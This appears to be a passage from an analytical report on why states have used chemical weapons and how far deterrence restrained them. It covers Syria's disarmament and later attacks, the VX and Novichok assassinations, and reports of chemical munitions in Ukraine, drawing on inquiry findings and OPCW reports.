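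Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) on 14 September. On 27 September the OPCW's Executive Council set a timetable for destroying the arsenal, and the UN Security Council endorsed it. The Security Council also threatened measures if Syria cheated, but imposing them would take another resolution, which Russia could veto.

A joint mission of the OPCW and the UN then worked in Syria from October 2013 to September 2014 (Trapp, 2015, *Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria*). Syria declared about 1,300 tons of chemicals, and ships carried the last of them out in June 2014. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), other countries destroyed all the chemicals that left Syria, and inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

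Bombing could hardly have achieved as much. In *Ridding Syria of Chemical Weapons*, Zanders and Trapp argued that selective air strikes would not have changed the course of the war or made the arsenal useless.

Scholars usually expect deterring an act to be easier than making a government undo something, because a leader who gives way under threat does so in public. In Syria "exactly the opposite happened", Knopf told Middlebury, where he teaches. The book's explanation is that Russia's promise of backing let Assad hand over his stocks without expecting to lose power. Obama could not make such a promise. He had called for Assad to go, and Assad remembered that Muammar Gaddafi of Libya had given up his weapons programmes and that NATO had later helped overthrow him.

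A less flattering explanation is that Assad gave up weapons he could spare. An arsenal meant to deter Israel was of limited use against lightly armed rebels in Syrian suburbs. The deal also meant that other countries needed his government's cooperation while the weapons were being removed. Both explanations can be true, but this one fits better with what Syria did next.

### Chlorine, then sarin again

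In April 2014, while ships were still removing Syria's declared stocks, helicopters began dropping containers of chlorine on rebel-held villages in the north-west. Syria could still lawfully keep chlorine for civilian use. The OPCW sent a fact-finding mission, and in March 2015 the Security Council passed a resolution condemning the use of chlorine as a weapon, but the United States did not strike.

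Chlorine is far less lethal than sarin, but it sinks into the cellars where people shelter from ordinary bombs and drives them out. Quillen writes that the weak response left Assad unsure where the red line was, since only sarin seemed to carry a serious risk of military strikes. The government stayed below that threshold for most of the next three years. It seems to have adjusted its methods to what it expected outsiders to tolerate, as Hussein Kamil's staff did when they chose an agent to use near Karbala. Deterrence affected Syria's choice of weapon but did not stop the attacks.

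Sarin attacks resumed in March 2017. OPCW investigators later found that Syrian aircraft had dropped sarin on the town of Ltamenah on 24 and 30 March, and that a helicopter had dropped chlorine on the hospital there on 25 March. On 4 April an aircraft dropped sarin on Khan Shaykhun, killing more than 80 people.

Moran, Bowen and Knopf suggest that President Donald Trump had reassured Assad too much by focusing on the Islamic State group. On 30 March American officials said publicly that removing Assad was no longer a priority. They did so six days after the first attack on Ltamenah, so their remarks cannot have caused it, but Trump had been saying similar things since his election campaign.

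These attacks are harder to explain as acts of a desperate ruler. Rebels had begun an offensive towards Hama that month, but Assad had Russian air support and had retaken Aleppo the previous December. In the spring of 2017 the government seems to have used sarin to deal with a local military problem. Quillen complains that the book sometimes infers from Assad's use of sarin that he felt threatened, which would make the theory impossible to refute.

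### The strikes of 2017 and 2018

On 7 April 2017 the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at Shayrat, the air base from which it believed the aircraft had taken off. American officers warned Russia beforehand, and Syrian planes were flying from the base again within about a day. In June the White House said it had seen preparations for another chemical attack and Assad would "pay a heavy price" if it went ahead. No attack on that scale followed that summer.

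OPCW investigators have not attributed any sarin attack after the 2017 strike to the government, which is the best evidence that the strike worked. But chlorine attacks continued. The investigators found that a Syrian helicopter dropped chlorine on Saraqib on 4 February 2018, and that another dropped two chlorine cylinders on Douma, the last rebel-held town in eastern Ghouta, on 7 April. They identified 43 people who died in Douma. The next day, the rebel group holding the town agreed to leave, so the government may have judged the attack a success.

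A week later the United States, Britain and France fired 105 missiles at a research centre near Damascus and two sites near Homs. This was the first military retaliation for a chlorine attack. The allies chose their targets to avoid killing Russians or endangering Assad's rule, so the strike was still not the kind of threat that Moran, Bowen and Knopf recommend.

Reports of chemical attacks almost stopped after the second strike. The main exception was in May 2019, when the United States accused the government of using chlorine against rebels in the hills of Latakia province. The timing suggests that the strike worked, but by then Assad had also retaken most of the country's cities and had less need of gas. Quillen describes the end of the attacks as "not coincidentally" linked to Assad's apparent victory.

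The Idlib region was the best place to test the two explanations. In September 2018 the three allies threatened a stronger response if Assad used gas in an expected assault there, but Russia and Turkey agreed on a truce before the assault began. When the army attacked in 2019 and early 2020, it took a large part of the region, almost entirely with conventional weapons. Deterrence could explain this, but an army with Russian air support might have fought the same way without any threat.

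### How many attacks were there?

The largest count comes from the Global Public Policy Institute, a think tank in Berlin. In 2019 its researchers judged 336 of almost 500 reported incidents credible, using witnesses, videos and other organisations' records. They attributed about 98 per cent of these to the government and the rest to the Islamic State group.

The Syrian Network for Human Rights, which relies on local monitors, medical workers and survivors, lists 222 attacks up to May 2019 and blames the government for 217, also about 98 per cent. UN bodies used stricter standards and examined far fewer cases. By 2018 the commission of inquiry set up by the UN Human Rights Council had documented 39 attacks. It attributed 33 to the government and left the other six unattributed. The OPCW's fact-finding mission investigated 74 reported incidents and found that chemical weapons were used, or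 probably used, in 20 of them.

The two lists draw on many of the same local reports, so their matching figure of 98 per cent is weaker confirmation than it appears. Most of those reports came from rebel areas, so the lists may omit some attacks on government territory. But many of the attacks came from helicopters, which the rebels did not have, and no plausible number of missed cases would change the conclusion about who was mainly responsible.

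About 90 per cent of the 336 attacks counted by the Berlin institute happened after Ghouta, and so after the government had faced the most serious threat of force and promised to disarm. The deal failed badly if judged by the number of attacks, but no later attack was on the scale of Ghouta. The Syrian Network counts about 1,500 people killed in all the attacks, more than two thirds of them at Ghouta. Disarmament probably helped prevent another attack of that size, since a government that had surrendered most of its sarin would have found one harder to carry out.

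### Who was allowed to name the attacker?

After Ghouta, governments let the OPCW's fact-finding mission determine whether a chemical weapon had been used, but not who had used it. In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a team from the UN and the OPCW that could identify those responsible.

The joint team attributed three chlorine attacks and the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun to the Syrian government, and two mustard attacks to the Islamic State group. For Khan Shaykhun, it relied on the crater, videos and chemical markers in the sarin that matched Syria's stocks. Syria called the attack a fabrication. Russia first suggested that a conventional bomb had hit a rebel chemical store, and later that someone had set off a device on the ground. After examining these possibilities, the team judged that the crater was consistent with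 a bomb dropped from the air.

Russia replied that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun and had visited Shayrat without taking samples. Both were real weaknesses, though the investigators had stayed away from Khan Shaykhun because they considered it unsafe. A longer investigation might have dealt with these weaknesses, but Russia vetoed an extension of the team's mandate in October 2017, two days before the Khan Shaykhun findings came out. It vetoed two more proposed extensions in November, the last for only 30 days, and the team closed.

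The members of the CWC, none of whom has a veto, responded in June 2018 by voting to give the OPCW its own team to identify who carried out chemical attacks. According to the OPCW, this Investigation and Identification Team covers cases the joint team had not reported on and passes its evidence to a UN body that prepares files for prosecutors.

### The dispute over Douma

Russia and Syria said rescue workers had staged the attack on Douma, and in April 2018 they brought residents to The Hague who said they had seen no chemical casualties. OPCW inspectors did not reach the site until two weeks after the attack. By then the dead had been buried, and nobody exhumed the bodies for testing.

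In the fact-finding mission's interim report, which accompanied the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 23 July 2018 from the Secretary-General* (2018), inspectors reported finding various chlorinated compounds but no nerve agent. In its final report in March 2019, the mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon.

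Leaked documents then showed that some OPCW staff disagreed. Ian Henderson, an engineer, had judged that the two cylinders were more probably placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. A second inspector objected that managers had removed doubts from a draft of the interim report. Toxicologists the OPCW consulted in 2018 also thought the victims' rapid collapse did not fit chlorine poisoning.

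The OPCW replied in February 2020 that Henderson had not been a member of the mission, and that the other inspector had left before most of the analysis. This reply addressed the critics' standing more than their arguments. The attribution team responded more fully in January 2023, after commissioning new studies of the damage, the wreckage and the spread of the gas. It concluded that a government helicopter had dropped both cylinders, and that the high concentration of gas inside the building could explain why people died so quickly. It also investigated the claim that the attack was staged and found no evidence for it.

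Russia and several former officials still reject that conclusion. Later studies cannot make up for the lack of autopsies, so the evidence for Douma is weaker than for Khan Shaykhun. But the critics have not explained how anyone could have assembled dozens of bodies with the same symptoms in a besieged town under bombardment. Even if they were right about Douma, that would not disprove the other attacks.

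### What did losing a vote achieve?

In July 2020, after the attribution team's findings on Ltamenah, the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind those attacks, declare all its remaining weapons and resolve the gaps in its 2013 declaration. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the OPCW's members voted by 87 to 15 to suspend some of Syria's rights, including its vote and its right to sit on the Council, which they had never done to a member before.

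The suspension did not make Assad disclose anything, and it cannot have ended the chemical attacks because it came almost two years after the last widely reported one. But it put the members' judgement on record and gave the government that replaced Assad's an incentive to cooperate.

The rules required Syria to complete all the overdue steps before it could recover its rights. As of May 2026, it had not completed any of them, OPCW reported. The members had already made an exception that let the Council restore the rights in view of any progress, while declaring that this set no precedent. The Council restored them in July 2026, according to Eyon's *Syria welcomes OPCW decision to regain its rights and privileges* (2026). Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) cites a "significant change in circumstances" as the reason.

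### Why was there no gas in December 2024?

Rebels took Damascus on 8 December 2024, after advancing for less than two weeks, and Assad fled to Russia. His forces do not seem to have used chemical weapons to stop them, which does not fit well with the theory that he used gas whenever his rule was in danger. The United States was making no threats about chemical weapons at the time, so Moran, Bowen and Knopf doubt that he was deterred. They point instead to the speed of the collapse and the weakness of his army.

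Quillen is unconvinced and asks why Assad did not at least try to use chemical weapons. Hidden munitions were later discovered, so a complete lack of weapons cannot be the answer. But a leader also needs pilots and technicians who will carry out the order, and by then much of the army had stopped fighting. Saddam Hussein had planned for a breakdown in command in 1991 by arranging for someone else to give the order if he could not.

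### What inspectors found after Assad

Israel bombed chemical weapons sites soon after Assad fell, to keep the contents away from extremists. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, later told Flatoff's magazine that the strikes had made it harder to trace what was left.

The new government let OPCW teams in from March 2025. Syria had declared 26 sites, and the OPCW now suspected more than 100 others. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 places, interviewed former weapons experts and collected thousands of pages of documents. Samples from corroding barrels buried at one undeclared site contained a chemical warfare agent. The UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* reported that evidence from an undeclared site pointed to a highly toxic nerve agent. Inspectors had to leave in March 2026 because of the war between Iran, the United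 States and Israel, and returned that spring.

In May the teams found munitions at several undeclared sites near the coast and in central Syria. The Syrian mission counted 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions, according to Fenix Insight. The bombs resembled those used on Ltamenah in 2017, and the other munitions resembled the rockets fired at Ghouta. *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (Sampson, 2026) reports the same resemblance for the bombs. Abdulghany's *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* adds that the teams recovered ingredients for sarin and an additive that had helped tie government forces to both attacks.

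These finds weaken the old denials because the government was secretly keeping rockets of the type used at Ghouta. They are not direct evidence about Douma, where the weapon was chlorine. Russia's delegate told the Security Council that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself" and was assigning blame too quickly, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

### Was the 2013 declaration a fraud?

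Abdulghany, head of the Syrian Network for Human Rights, calls the declaration a deliberate fraud, and Britain told the Security Council that Assad had tried to deceive the world. The OPCW (2026) had already said that new information supported its earlier conclusion that Assad's government had withheld the extent of the programme. Bookkeeping errors would not explain complete munitions at several secret sites.

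It is less clear how much Assad hid in 2013 and how much his government made afterwards. A bomb found in 2026 does not by itself show when it was built or filled, though the captured documents may. Either act would have broken the CWC. If Assad hid the weapons in 2013, the original inspectors missed them, but if his government made them later, Syria rebuilt part of its programme under continuing scrutiny.

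Inspectors raised 26 problems with Syria's declaration from 2014 onwards, resolved seven, and kept reporting that the remaining 19 might involve large quantities of undeclared agents and munitions. They could identify inconsistencies in the declaration, but could not find the weapons without help from people who knew where to look. Assad's government did not provide that help in ten years. His successors cooperated, which led inspectors to a large cache in a little over a year.

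The amount found so far is small compared with the 1,300 tons that left the country, so the 2013 deal removed most of a dangerous arsenal. But even a small reserve was enough to poison a town, and France has warned that the finds are only beginning to show how much Assad concealed. Katoub does not expect Syria to ever produce a completely accurate declaration.

Unsecured leftovers are also dangerous in themselves. The army opened an investigation after 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo that Syria had reported to the OPCW. Sampson cites a Pentagon watchdog's warning that the new authorities would probably struggle to control the country's divided security forces.

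### Destruction and trials

Destruction began in August 2026, when OPCW teams verified that Syria had destroyed 42 of the bombs. The OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, called it the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014 (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). Syria announced the work to the Security Council on 3 September. Syria's UN envoy, Ibrahim Olabi, said the aim was to keep such weapons from "the wrong hands" (L'Orient Today, *Syria begins destroying Assad era chemical weapon materials*). In early November inspectors identified what they believed was more equipment from the programme. On 26 November Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*).

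Prosecutions are at an earlier stage. By late May 2026 Syria had detained 18 people suspected of involvement in the chemical weapons programme, including former senior officers and technical officials, according to Statement's *OPCW Finds Undeclared Chemical Weapons in Syria* (2026). CNA's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026) reports that the government was preparing the first court hearing in September. Katoub argues that holding people to account will help prevent further attacks. Trials might persuade officers elsewhere that they could face prison for obeying an order to use chemical weapons, though Assad's officers could have expected prison only if their government fell.

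French judges issued an arrest warrant for Assad in 2023 over the sarin attacks of August 2013. France's highest court cancelled it in July 2025 because he had been a serving head of state when it was issued, and the judges issued a new one within days. He remains in Russia, which has shown no sign of handing him over.

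## Why have states used nerve agents and toxins to kill individuals?

According to the governments that investigated, North Korea and Russia used nerve agents or toxins in four attacks on three men between 2017 and 2024. Although none was mass-casualty use, the attacks bear on part of the restraint claim because the attackers broke a ban that nearly every state accepts, twice did so in a country they were not at war with, and killed a woman who had no connection with any of the targets.

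### A murder at Kuala Lumpur airport

On 13 February 2017, two women at Kuala Lumpur airport smeared poison on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the estranged half-brother of North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-un. He died that day, and on 24 February Malaysian police announced that the poison was the nerve agent VX. *Malaysian Police Say Kim Jong Nam Killed with VX Nerve Agent* (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2017) reports that the only assassins previously known to have used VX were members of Aum Shinrikyo. *Trump Administration Says North Korea Used VX* (Miller, 2018) adds that Kim was carrying an antidote, so he may have expected such an attack.

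Malaysia charged the two women with murder, and its prime minister, Najib Razak, directly blamed North Korea. VICE News reported that North Korea denied the accusation. Haas (2017), in *Did North Korea's Use of VX Nerve Agent Violate International Law?*, noted a month after the killing that nobody had yet confirmed who was behind it. The United States formally concluded in February 2018 that North Korea was responsible, but PBS's *State Department determines North Korea used chemical weapons* (2018) reported that officials published no justification.

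The evidence that VX killed Kim is therefore much better than the public evidence about who ordered the killing. Aum's murders show that a private group can make VX, so its use does not prove that a state was involved. But it is hard to think of a private group with a reason to kill Kim. His half-brother had an obvious motive, since a member of the ruling family living abroad might one day have become a rival.

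### Novichok in Salisbury and Amesbury

Sergei Skripal was a former officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. A Russian court convicted him of treason for spying, but in 2010 Russia pardoned him and let him go to Britain in a prisoner exchange. He settled in Salisbury, in southern England, under his own name. On 4 March 2018 he and his daughter Yulia, who had flown in from Moscow the day before, collapsed in the city centre. Both survived after long periods of unconsciousness. A detective who went to Skripal's house was also seriously poisoned, and four other people were less seriously injured.

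On 30 June, seven miles away in Amesbury, Charlie Rowley gave his partner, Dawn Sturgess, a bottle that he thought was perfume but that contained a Novichok nerve agent. She put some on her wrists and collapsed soon afterwards. Sturgess, a 44-year-old mother of three, died on 8 July. Rowley also fell gravely ill but survived.

Her death led to a public inquiry under Lord Hughes, a former UK Supreme Court judge, who heard 40 witnesses in public and more in secret. His *Report into the death of Dawn Sturgess* (Hughes, 2025) is the fullest public evidence on any of the four attacks. Britain's defence laboratory identified the agent as a Novichok, one of a group that Soviet chemists had invented in a secret programme in the 1970s. The OPCW took its own samples and had foreign laboratories confirm the result. Later British tests found that the poisons in Salisbury and Amesbury very probably came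 from the same batch, which was so pure that a laboratory without a state's facilities would have struggled to make it.

The police also traced the people who brought the poison. Two men using the names Alexander Petrov and Ruslan Boshirov flew from Moscow to London on 2 March and made four trips to the area around Skripal's house over the next two days. They left for Moscow on the evening of the attack. Hughes was sure that the two had put the poison on Skripal's front door, that a third man supported them, and that all three belonged to the same GRU unit. He used "sure" only for facts established beyond reasonable doubt. British prosecutors have charged the three men, but Russia refuses to extradite them.

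Petrov and Boshirov told the Russian broadcaster RT that they had come as tourists. Hughes called parts of their story ludicrous, since on each trip they had first headed away from the city centre and its sights. The Russian embassy in London described the affair as "a blatant provocation by the British authorities", and Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, suggested that Britain had staged it because of its difficulties over Brexit. Lavrov also said that a laboratory working for the OPCW had found a chemical that does not occur in Russian nerve agents. The OPCW had added that chemical to the samples itself as a tracking substance.

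Hughes examined the staging theory at length, although Russia took no part in the inquiry. He accepted that Britain could lawfully hold small amounts of nerve agent for defensive research. He also agreed with the embassy that Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, had exaggerated some of Vladimir Putin's 2010 remarks about traitors. But for the theory to be true, British officials would have had to choose Skripal as their victim within hours of learning that two Russians were travelling to Salisbury, and then count on both men walking past his house. The theory also doesn't explain why those officials would leave a bottle of nerve agent where it might kill British people.

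### Did Putin authorise the attack?

Hughes considered whether the three men might have acted on their own, out of anger at Skripal, an officer who had betrayed their service, but rejected the idea for three reasons. Russia probably restricts access to Novichok tightly. The president had pardoned Skripal, and junior officers were unlikely to override that on their own. And a senior British official who had long studied the Russian state testified that anything likely to cause an international crisis would need approval from above.

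From this Hughes was sure that someone at a very high level had authorised the attack. He concluded that it must have been President Putin, because power in Russia is so concentrated in him. At least in the public part of the report, this finding is an inference from how the Russian government works. Hughes also heard secret evidence about who was responsible, which outsiders cannot check. In a press release issued the same day, *UK cracks down on Russian intelligence agency authorised by Putin*, the UK government said the inquiry had found that Putin "personally ordered" the operation. That is a slightly stronger claim than Hughes made, since he wrote that Putin authorised it. The Russian embassy dismissed the accusations as "baseless and senseless", according to GDN Online, and accused London of trying to disrupt peace talks over Ukraine.

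### The discarded bottle

Hughes was sure that Petrov and Boshirov had left the bottle behind. He thought that Rowley, who often searched bins for things to sell, had probably found it within days of the attack and kept it among his belongings until June. No one can be certain, because Rowley's memory was unreliable and he gave police several conflicting accounts. But the city emptied its bins at least once a week, so the bottle could hardly have stayed in one for four months.

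Hughes judged that even a small quantity of the liquid could have killed many thousands of people, and he called leaving it behind "astonishingly reckless". That estimate reflects how poisonous the liquid was, but a lost bottle was much more likely to kill whoever opened it and perhaps a few people nearby, as it did. Still, the two men could not know who would open it or where. The attack on the house was also careless, because a neighbour, a postman or a paramedic might have touched the door, and the attackers knew that Yulia Skripal was staying there.

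Hughes held everyone involved in the assassination attempt, including those who authorised it, morally responsible for Sturgess's death. Nothing suggests that anyone in Moscow wanted her dead, or even planned for the bottle to stay in England. But whoever approved the operation accepted the use of an extremely dangerous poison in a busy city.

### Two poisonings of Alexei Navalny

Alexei Navalny, a prominent opponent of Putin, fell ill on a flight from Tomsk to Moscow on 20 August 2020. The plane made an emergency landing at Omsk, and two days later his family and supporters had him flown to a hospital in Berlin. In September the German government announced that tests had found a Novichok agent, and French and Swedish laboratories reached the same result.

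Germany then asked the OPCW for help. OPCW staff watched the hospital take fresh samples from Navalny, kept them in their own custody and sent them to two outside laboratories. The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2020) concluded that he had been exposed to a chemical that acts like a nerve agent and resembles the Novichok agents on the treaty's list, but is not itself listed. Maire, who investigated the case for a Council of Europe committee, counted five separate tests that pointed to a substance of this type.

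The OPCW did not say who had poisoned Navalny. Two UN human rights experts later held Russia responsible, and the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had failed to investigate properly, without ruling on who did it. *'We Owe Nothing to Anyone'* (The Moscow Times, 2020) reports that Russia's envoy to the OPCW rejected the OPCW's findings. Russia complained that it had no access to the samples taken abroad and said that tests in Omsk had found no poison. That leaves Russia without an explanation for his weeks in a coma. The case against the Russian state is strong and rests on the agent, the motive and the place, though no court or inquiry has examined the suspects' movements as Hughes did for Salisbury.

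In Meduza's *OPCW confirms that Navalny was poisoned with a toxin resembling Novichok* (2020), Navalny's associate Leonid Volkov argued that an unlisted agent meant Russia was still developing new ones. The poison could instead have been an old one that outsiders had not seen, since Soviet chemists reportedly made many variants before 1990 and the treaty's list covers only some of the Novichok group. There is other evidence that Russia continued the work. In 2018 Britain's national security adviser told NATO that, according to intelligence, Russia had produced and stored small quantities of Novichok agents in the 2000s.

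Navalny went back to Russia and died in an Arctic prison on 16 February 2024. Russian authorities said he died of natural causes. On 14 February 2026, Britain, France, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands announced that their laboratories had found epibatidine, a poison known from South American frogs, in samples from Navalny. Meduza's *Scientists in five European countries confirmed that Alexey Navalny was killed* (2026) says someone had smuggled the samples out of Russia.

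In the Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026), the five governments said tests had "conclusively confirmed" that the toxin was present, but only that poisoning was "highly likely" to have caused Navalny's death. They blamed Russia because the toxin does not occur there naturally and because Navalny was in a Russian prison, where the state had the means, motive and opportunity. They accused Russia of breaking both the CWC and the Biological Weapons Convention, and reported the case to the OPCW. Moscow called the finding "a Western propaganda hoax", according to Reuters' *European allies say Navalny was poisoned by dart frog toxin* (2026).

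The evidence for the second poisoning is weaker in one respect than the evidence for the first. OPCW staff watched the samples being taken from Navalny in 2020, but unnamed people handled the 2024 samples before they reached a laboratory. The five governments did not publish the analyses with their statement, and all five oppose Russia in the war in Ukraine. But faking the result would have required planting an exotic toxin in the samples or persuading laboratories in five countries to lie. If the toxin was in Navalny's body when he died, it is very hard to see how anyone but his jailers, or people they let in, could have given it to him.

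### A message or a disguise?

A gun is cheaper and more reliable than a nerve agent, and Skripal survived being poisoned with one. A state may still choose poison because it hides the crime. The victim may fall ill hours later and somewhere else, and doctors may suspect an ordinary illness or an overdose, so the killer can leave the country before anyone starts looking. The opposite explanation is that the attacker wants people to recognise the weapon. Very few governments could obtain a Novichok agent, so other defectors can infer who used it and what may happen to them.

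Hughes favoured the second explanation for Salisbury. He reasoned that professional operatives who only wanted Skripal dead could have made his death look like an accident. Because they used a nerve agent that laboratories were almost certain to find, he concluded that whoever sent them must have been willing to take the blame. He thought the most likely purpose was to demonstrate Russian power to audiences at home and abroad.

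There is some evidence against this. Salisbury's hospital first diagnosed opiate poisoning. Doctors came to suspect a nerve agent partly because a colleague had specialist training and contacts at the defence laboratory a few miles away. A hospital elsewhere might have taken longer, and GRU planners may have hoped that nobody would run the right tests. The false names, fake perfume packaging and tourist story were also attempts to hide something. Hughes himself wrote elsewhere in the report that the motive might remain uncertain, because Moscow may have believed that Skripal was helping Western intelligence services more than it had expected.

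The two explanations are easier to reconcile if the GRU meant to hide the men's identities but not the state's involvement. The false names Petrov and Boshirov helped the two men get home. Hughes considers the denials that followed a formality that "only the credulous" would take seriously. A weak denial, like the Soviet story about Sverdlovsk, can still give other governments an excuse not to act. Other defectors get the warning despite the denial, because they don't need proof that the state was responsible.

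North Korea's motive for using VX to kill Kim Jong Nam is harder to determine. DW's *US: N. Korea used VX to kill Kim Jong Un half-brother* (2018) reports that an American spokeswoman called the murder a "public display of contempt" for the ban on chemical weapons, and a killing in an international airport was unlikely to stay secret. But the attack may also have been meant to hide North Korea's role, since it left two women for the police to arrest and no North Korean official holding the poison. The police also took 11 days to name VX. Either a public or a concealed poisoning would have suited a ruler who wanted to frighten relatives and exiles, so the choice of VX does not show which one Pyongyang intended.

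Both attacks on Navalny look more like attempts to kill him undetected. In 2020 he was flying between Russian cities, and if he had died on board or in Omsk, Russian doctors would have examined the body and foreign laboratories would probably have had nothing to test. However, the authorities let him leave for Berlin while traces of the agent were still in his blood, which weakens this reading. They may have thought the traces had gone, or decided that a death in Omsk with his supporters watching would be worse for them. In 2024 they kept him in custody until he died and announced a natural death. Foreigners learned of the toxin only because someone took samples out of Russia. The choice of a toxin that nobody expects also suggests that the government did not want the world to notice.

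The agents seem to have served different purposes abroad and in Russia. Abroad, the attacker could not control the doctors or the police, so discovery was likely, and at Salisbury the attacker may have welcomed it. In Russia, the state controlled the hospital, the prison and the investigation, and the poison helped it deny that a crime had taken place. This pattern rests on only four attacks, so one new case could contradict it.

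### What did the attacks cost?

The Salisbury attack brought the largest diplomatic response. 5 Essex Chambers' *Dawn Sturgess Inquiry report published*, from barristers who worked on the inquiry, says that 28 countries expelled 153 Russian diplomats. According to Roul (2021), the European Union responded to the first attack on Navalny by sanctioning six senior Russian officials in October 2020, including Aleksandr Bortnikov, the head of the Federal Security Service (FSB).

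The attacks also changed the CWC. The treaty bans chemical weapons in general and places listed chemicals under specific controls. Members must declare and destroy stocks of chemicals on the strictest list, Schedule 1, except for small amounts for purposes such as protective research. According to Arms Control Today's *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (2020), the Skripal case led members to add four Novichok entries to that list in November 2019, effective 7 June 2020. Navalny fell ill about ten weeks later from a related chemical that the new entries did not cover. The general ban still applied, so using an unlisted agent gave Russia no legal protection.

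The penalties did North Korea little harm. The United States ended foreign aid and arms sales (Baker McKenzie, 2018), but North Korea was already under heavy sanctions and received little that Washington could take away. Washington announced the measures hours after South Korea reported a breakthrough in talks with Kim Jong-un about giving up nuclear weapons, and governments had more reason to pursue the talks than to punish a year-old murder.

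Further measures against Russia came years after the attacks. Britain sanctioned the entire GRU in December 2025, when Hughes published his findings, and summoned the Russian ambassador. In June 2026 the EU sanctioned 15 people, including judges, prosecutors and medical staff, and one organisation over Navalny's poisoning and death, according to The Brussels Times' *EU escalates sanctions on Russia as oil shipping, drone makers, propaganda targeted* (2026). The Sanctions Monitoring Board's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1541 of 3 July 2026* (2026) describes sanctions on six more Russians whom the EU linked to the development of epibatidine as a weapon. Some worked at a military research centre called Signal and at least one at GosNIIOKhT, the institute where Soviet chemists developed the Novichok group. Three days later Britain acted against seven people and two institutes, the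 Associated Press (2026) reported.

These penalties did not stop Russia from using such poisons. If the five governments are right, it poisoned Navalny twice after the expulsions of 2018. But Russia may have changed where it used them. Hughes knew of no other Novichok poisoning in Britain before or since 2018, and both attacks on Navalny took place inside Russia. The expulsions may have made operations in Europe harder or less attractive, or Moscow may have had no other target abroad whom it wanted to kill in this way. A few quiet years are not enough to show which is true.

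The penalties might also have led Russia to switch to a poison whose effects could pass for natural death, rather than give up poison, much as Assad's forces in Syria turned to chlorine when sarin had become risky. By 2024 Russia was fighting a war in Ukraine and already faced sanctions far heavier than any a single murder was likely to bring, so the threat of a few more would have done little to deter it. Sanctions on individual scientists may still discourage others from joining such work, particularly if they hope to travel or publish abroad, but none of the governments has offered evidence of this yet.

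### Why so few victims?

Russia kept Novichok agents while telling the OPCW that it had declared everything. Hughes was sure that Russia had them when it joined the CWC in 1997 and still had them in 2018, after inspectors had verified the destruction of its declared arsenal. But the intelligence Britain shared with NATO concerned only small quantities, and the murders are not evidence of a hidden stockpile large enough for war. Reports that Russia has used gas on the battlefield in Ukraine involve other chemicals, used for a different purpose.

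The cases are also not evidence that either government would kill at scale. Petrov and Boshirov carried enough poison to threaten a great many people and used it against one house. Neither the amount of poison nor concern for bystanders limited them. The simplest explanation is that a massacre in Salisbury would have gained Russia nothing. If so, their choice of a single target is weak evidence about restraint, because Russia would not have wanted to kill more people in the first place.

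Fear of the consequences may also have mattered. Britain belongs to NATO, and Moscow could expect expulsions and sanctions for attacking a former Russian spy but could not rule out war if it killed hundreds of British people. All three intended victims were also people the attacking government regarded as its own: a relative of the ruler, a former officer and a domestic opponent. Other governments could therefore condemn each attack without treating it as an act of war. This record is consistent with deterrence preventing large attacks but not small ones. However, the record would look the same if neither government had ever considered a large attack.

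## What do reports from Ukraine and Sudan show about the chemical weapons ban?

The poisonings of Skripal and Navalny used tiny amounts of poison against a handful of targets. Ukraine says Russian troops have used munitions containing hazardous chemicals on the battlefield more than 12,500 times since 2022. The United States has accused Sudan's army of using chemical weapons in 2024 in its war with a rival force. Neither case includes a known gas massacre, so neither counts as mass-casualty use. Both concern smaller attacks, which Syria's record suggests are much harder to deter.

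### Tear gas for police but not for soldiers

The CWC lets police use riot control agents, such as the tear gas CS, but bans them as a method of warfare. Soldiers inside a cloud of gas can't tell whether it is tear gas or something deadlier, and may retaliate with something worse. Tear gas also makes it easier to kill people by other means. American troops used CS in Vietnam to force fighters out of tunnels and bunkers, and the US government argued that the Geneva Protocol did not cover tear gas. The CWC's explicit rule makes that argument much harder to make.

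Chloropicrin is a choking agent that armies used in the First World War. It now has lawful uses in farming, but no army or police force may use it as a weapon. Shephard Media's *US accuses Russia of using banned chemical weapons in Ukraine* quotes the OPCW as saying that inhaling it fills the lungs with fluid, "essentially drowning those affected". A government caught using CS tear gas can offer the excuse that its police carry the same grenades, but it can't say that about chloropicrin.

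### What laboratories found in Ukraine

On 1 May 2024 the US State Department accused Russia of using both kinds of chemical against Ukrainian troops. But that month the OPCW called the accusations it had received from Ukraine and Russia "insufficiently substantiated" and noted that neither country had formally asked it to investigate, the Kyiv Independent reported.

The American case that Russia used chloropicrin later became stronger. FDD's *Syria Acts To Adhere to Chemical Weapons Convention, While Russia Doubles Down* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank, reports that a US government laboratory analysed a gas mask filter used by Ukrainian forces, and that in December 2024 the US government again concluded that Russia had used the agent. In July 2025 the Dutch and German intelligence services said that Russian use of CS and chloropicrin was widespread and growing. Outsiders cannot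 check most of the evidence behind these findings.

The OPCW has published more detail, but only about CS. It issued three reports after Ukraine asked it for technical help. The first reported that laboratories had found CS in a grenade and in soil from a trench after an incident on 20 September 2024 (OPCW, 2024). The second linked CS to three incidents in October 2024 (OPCW, 2025).

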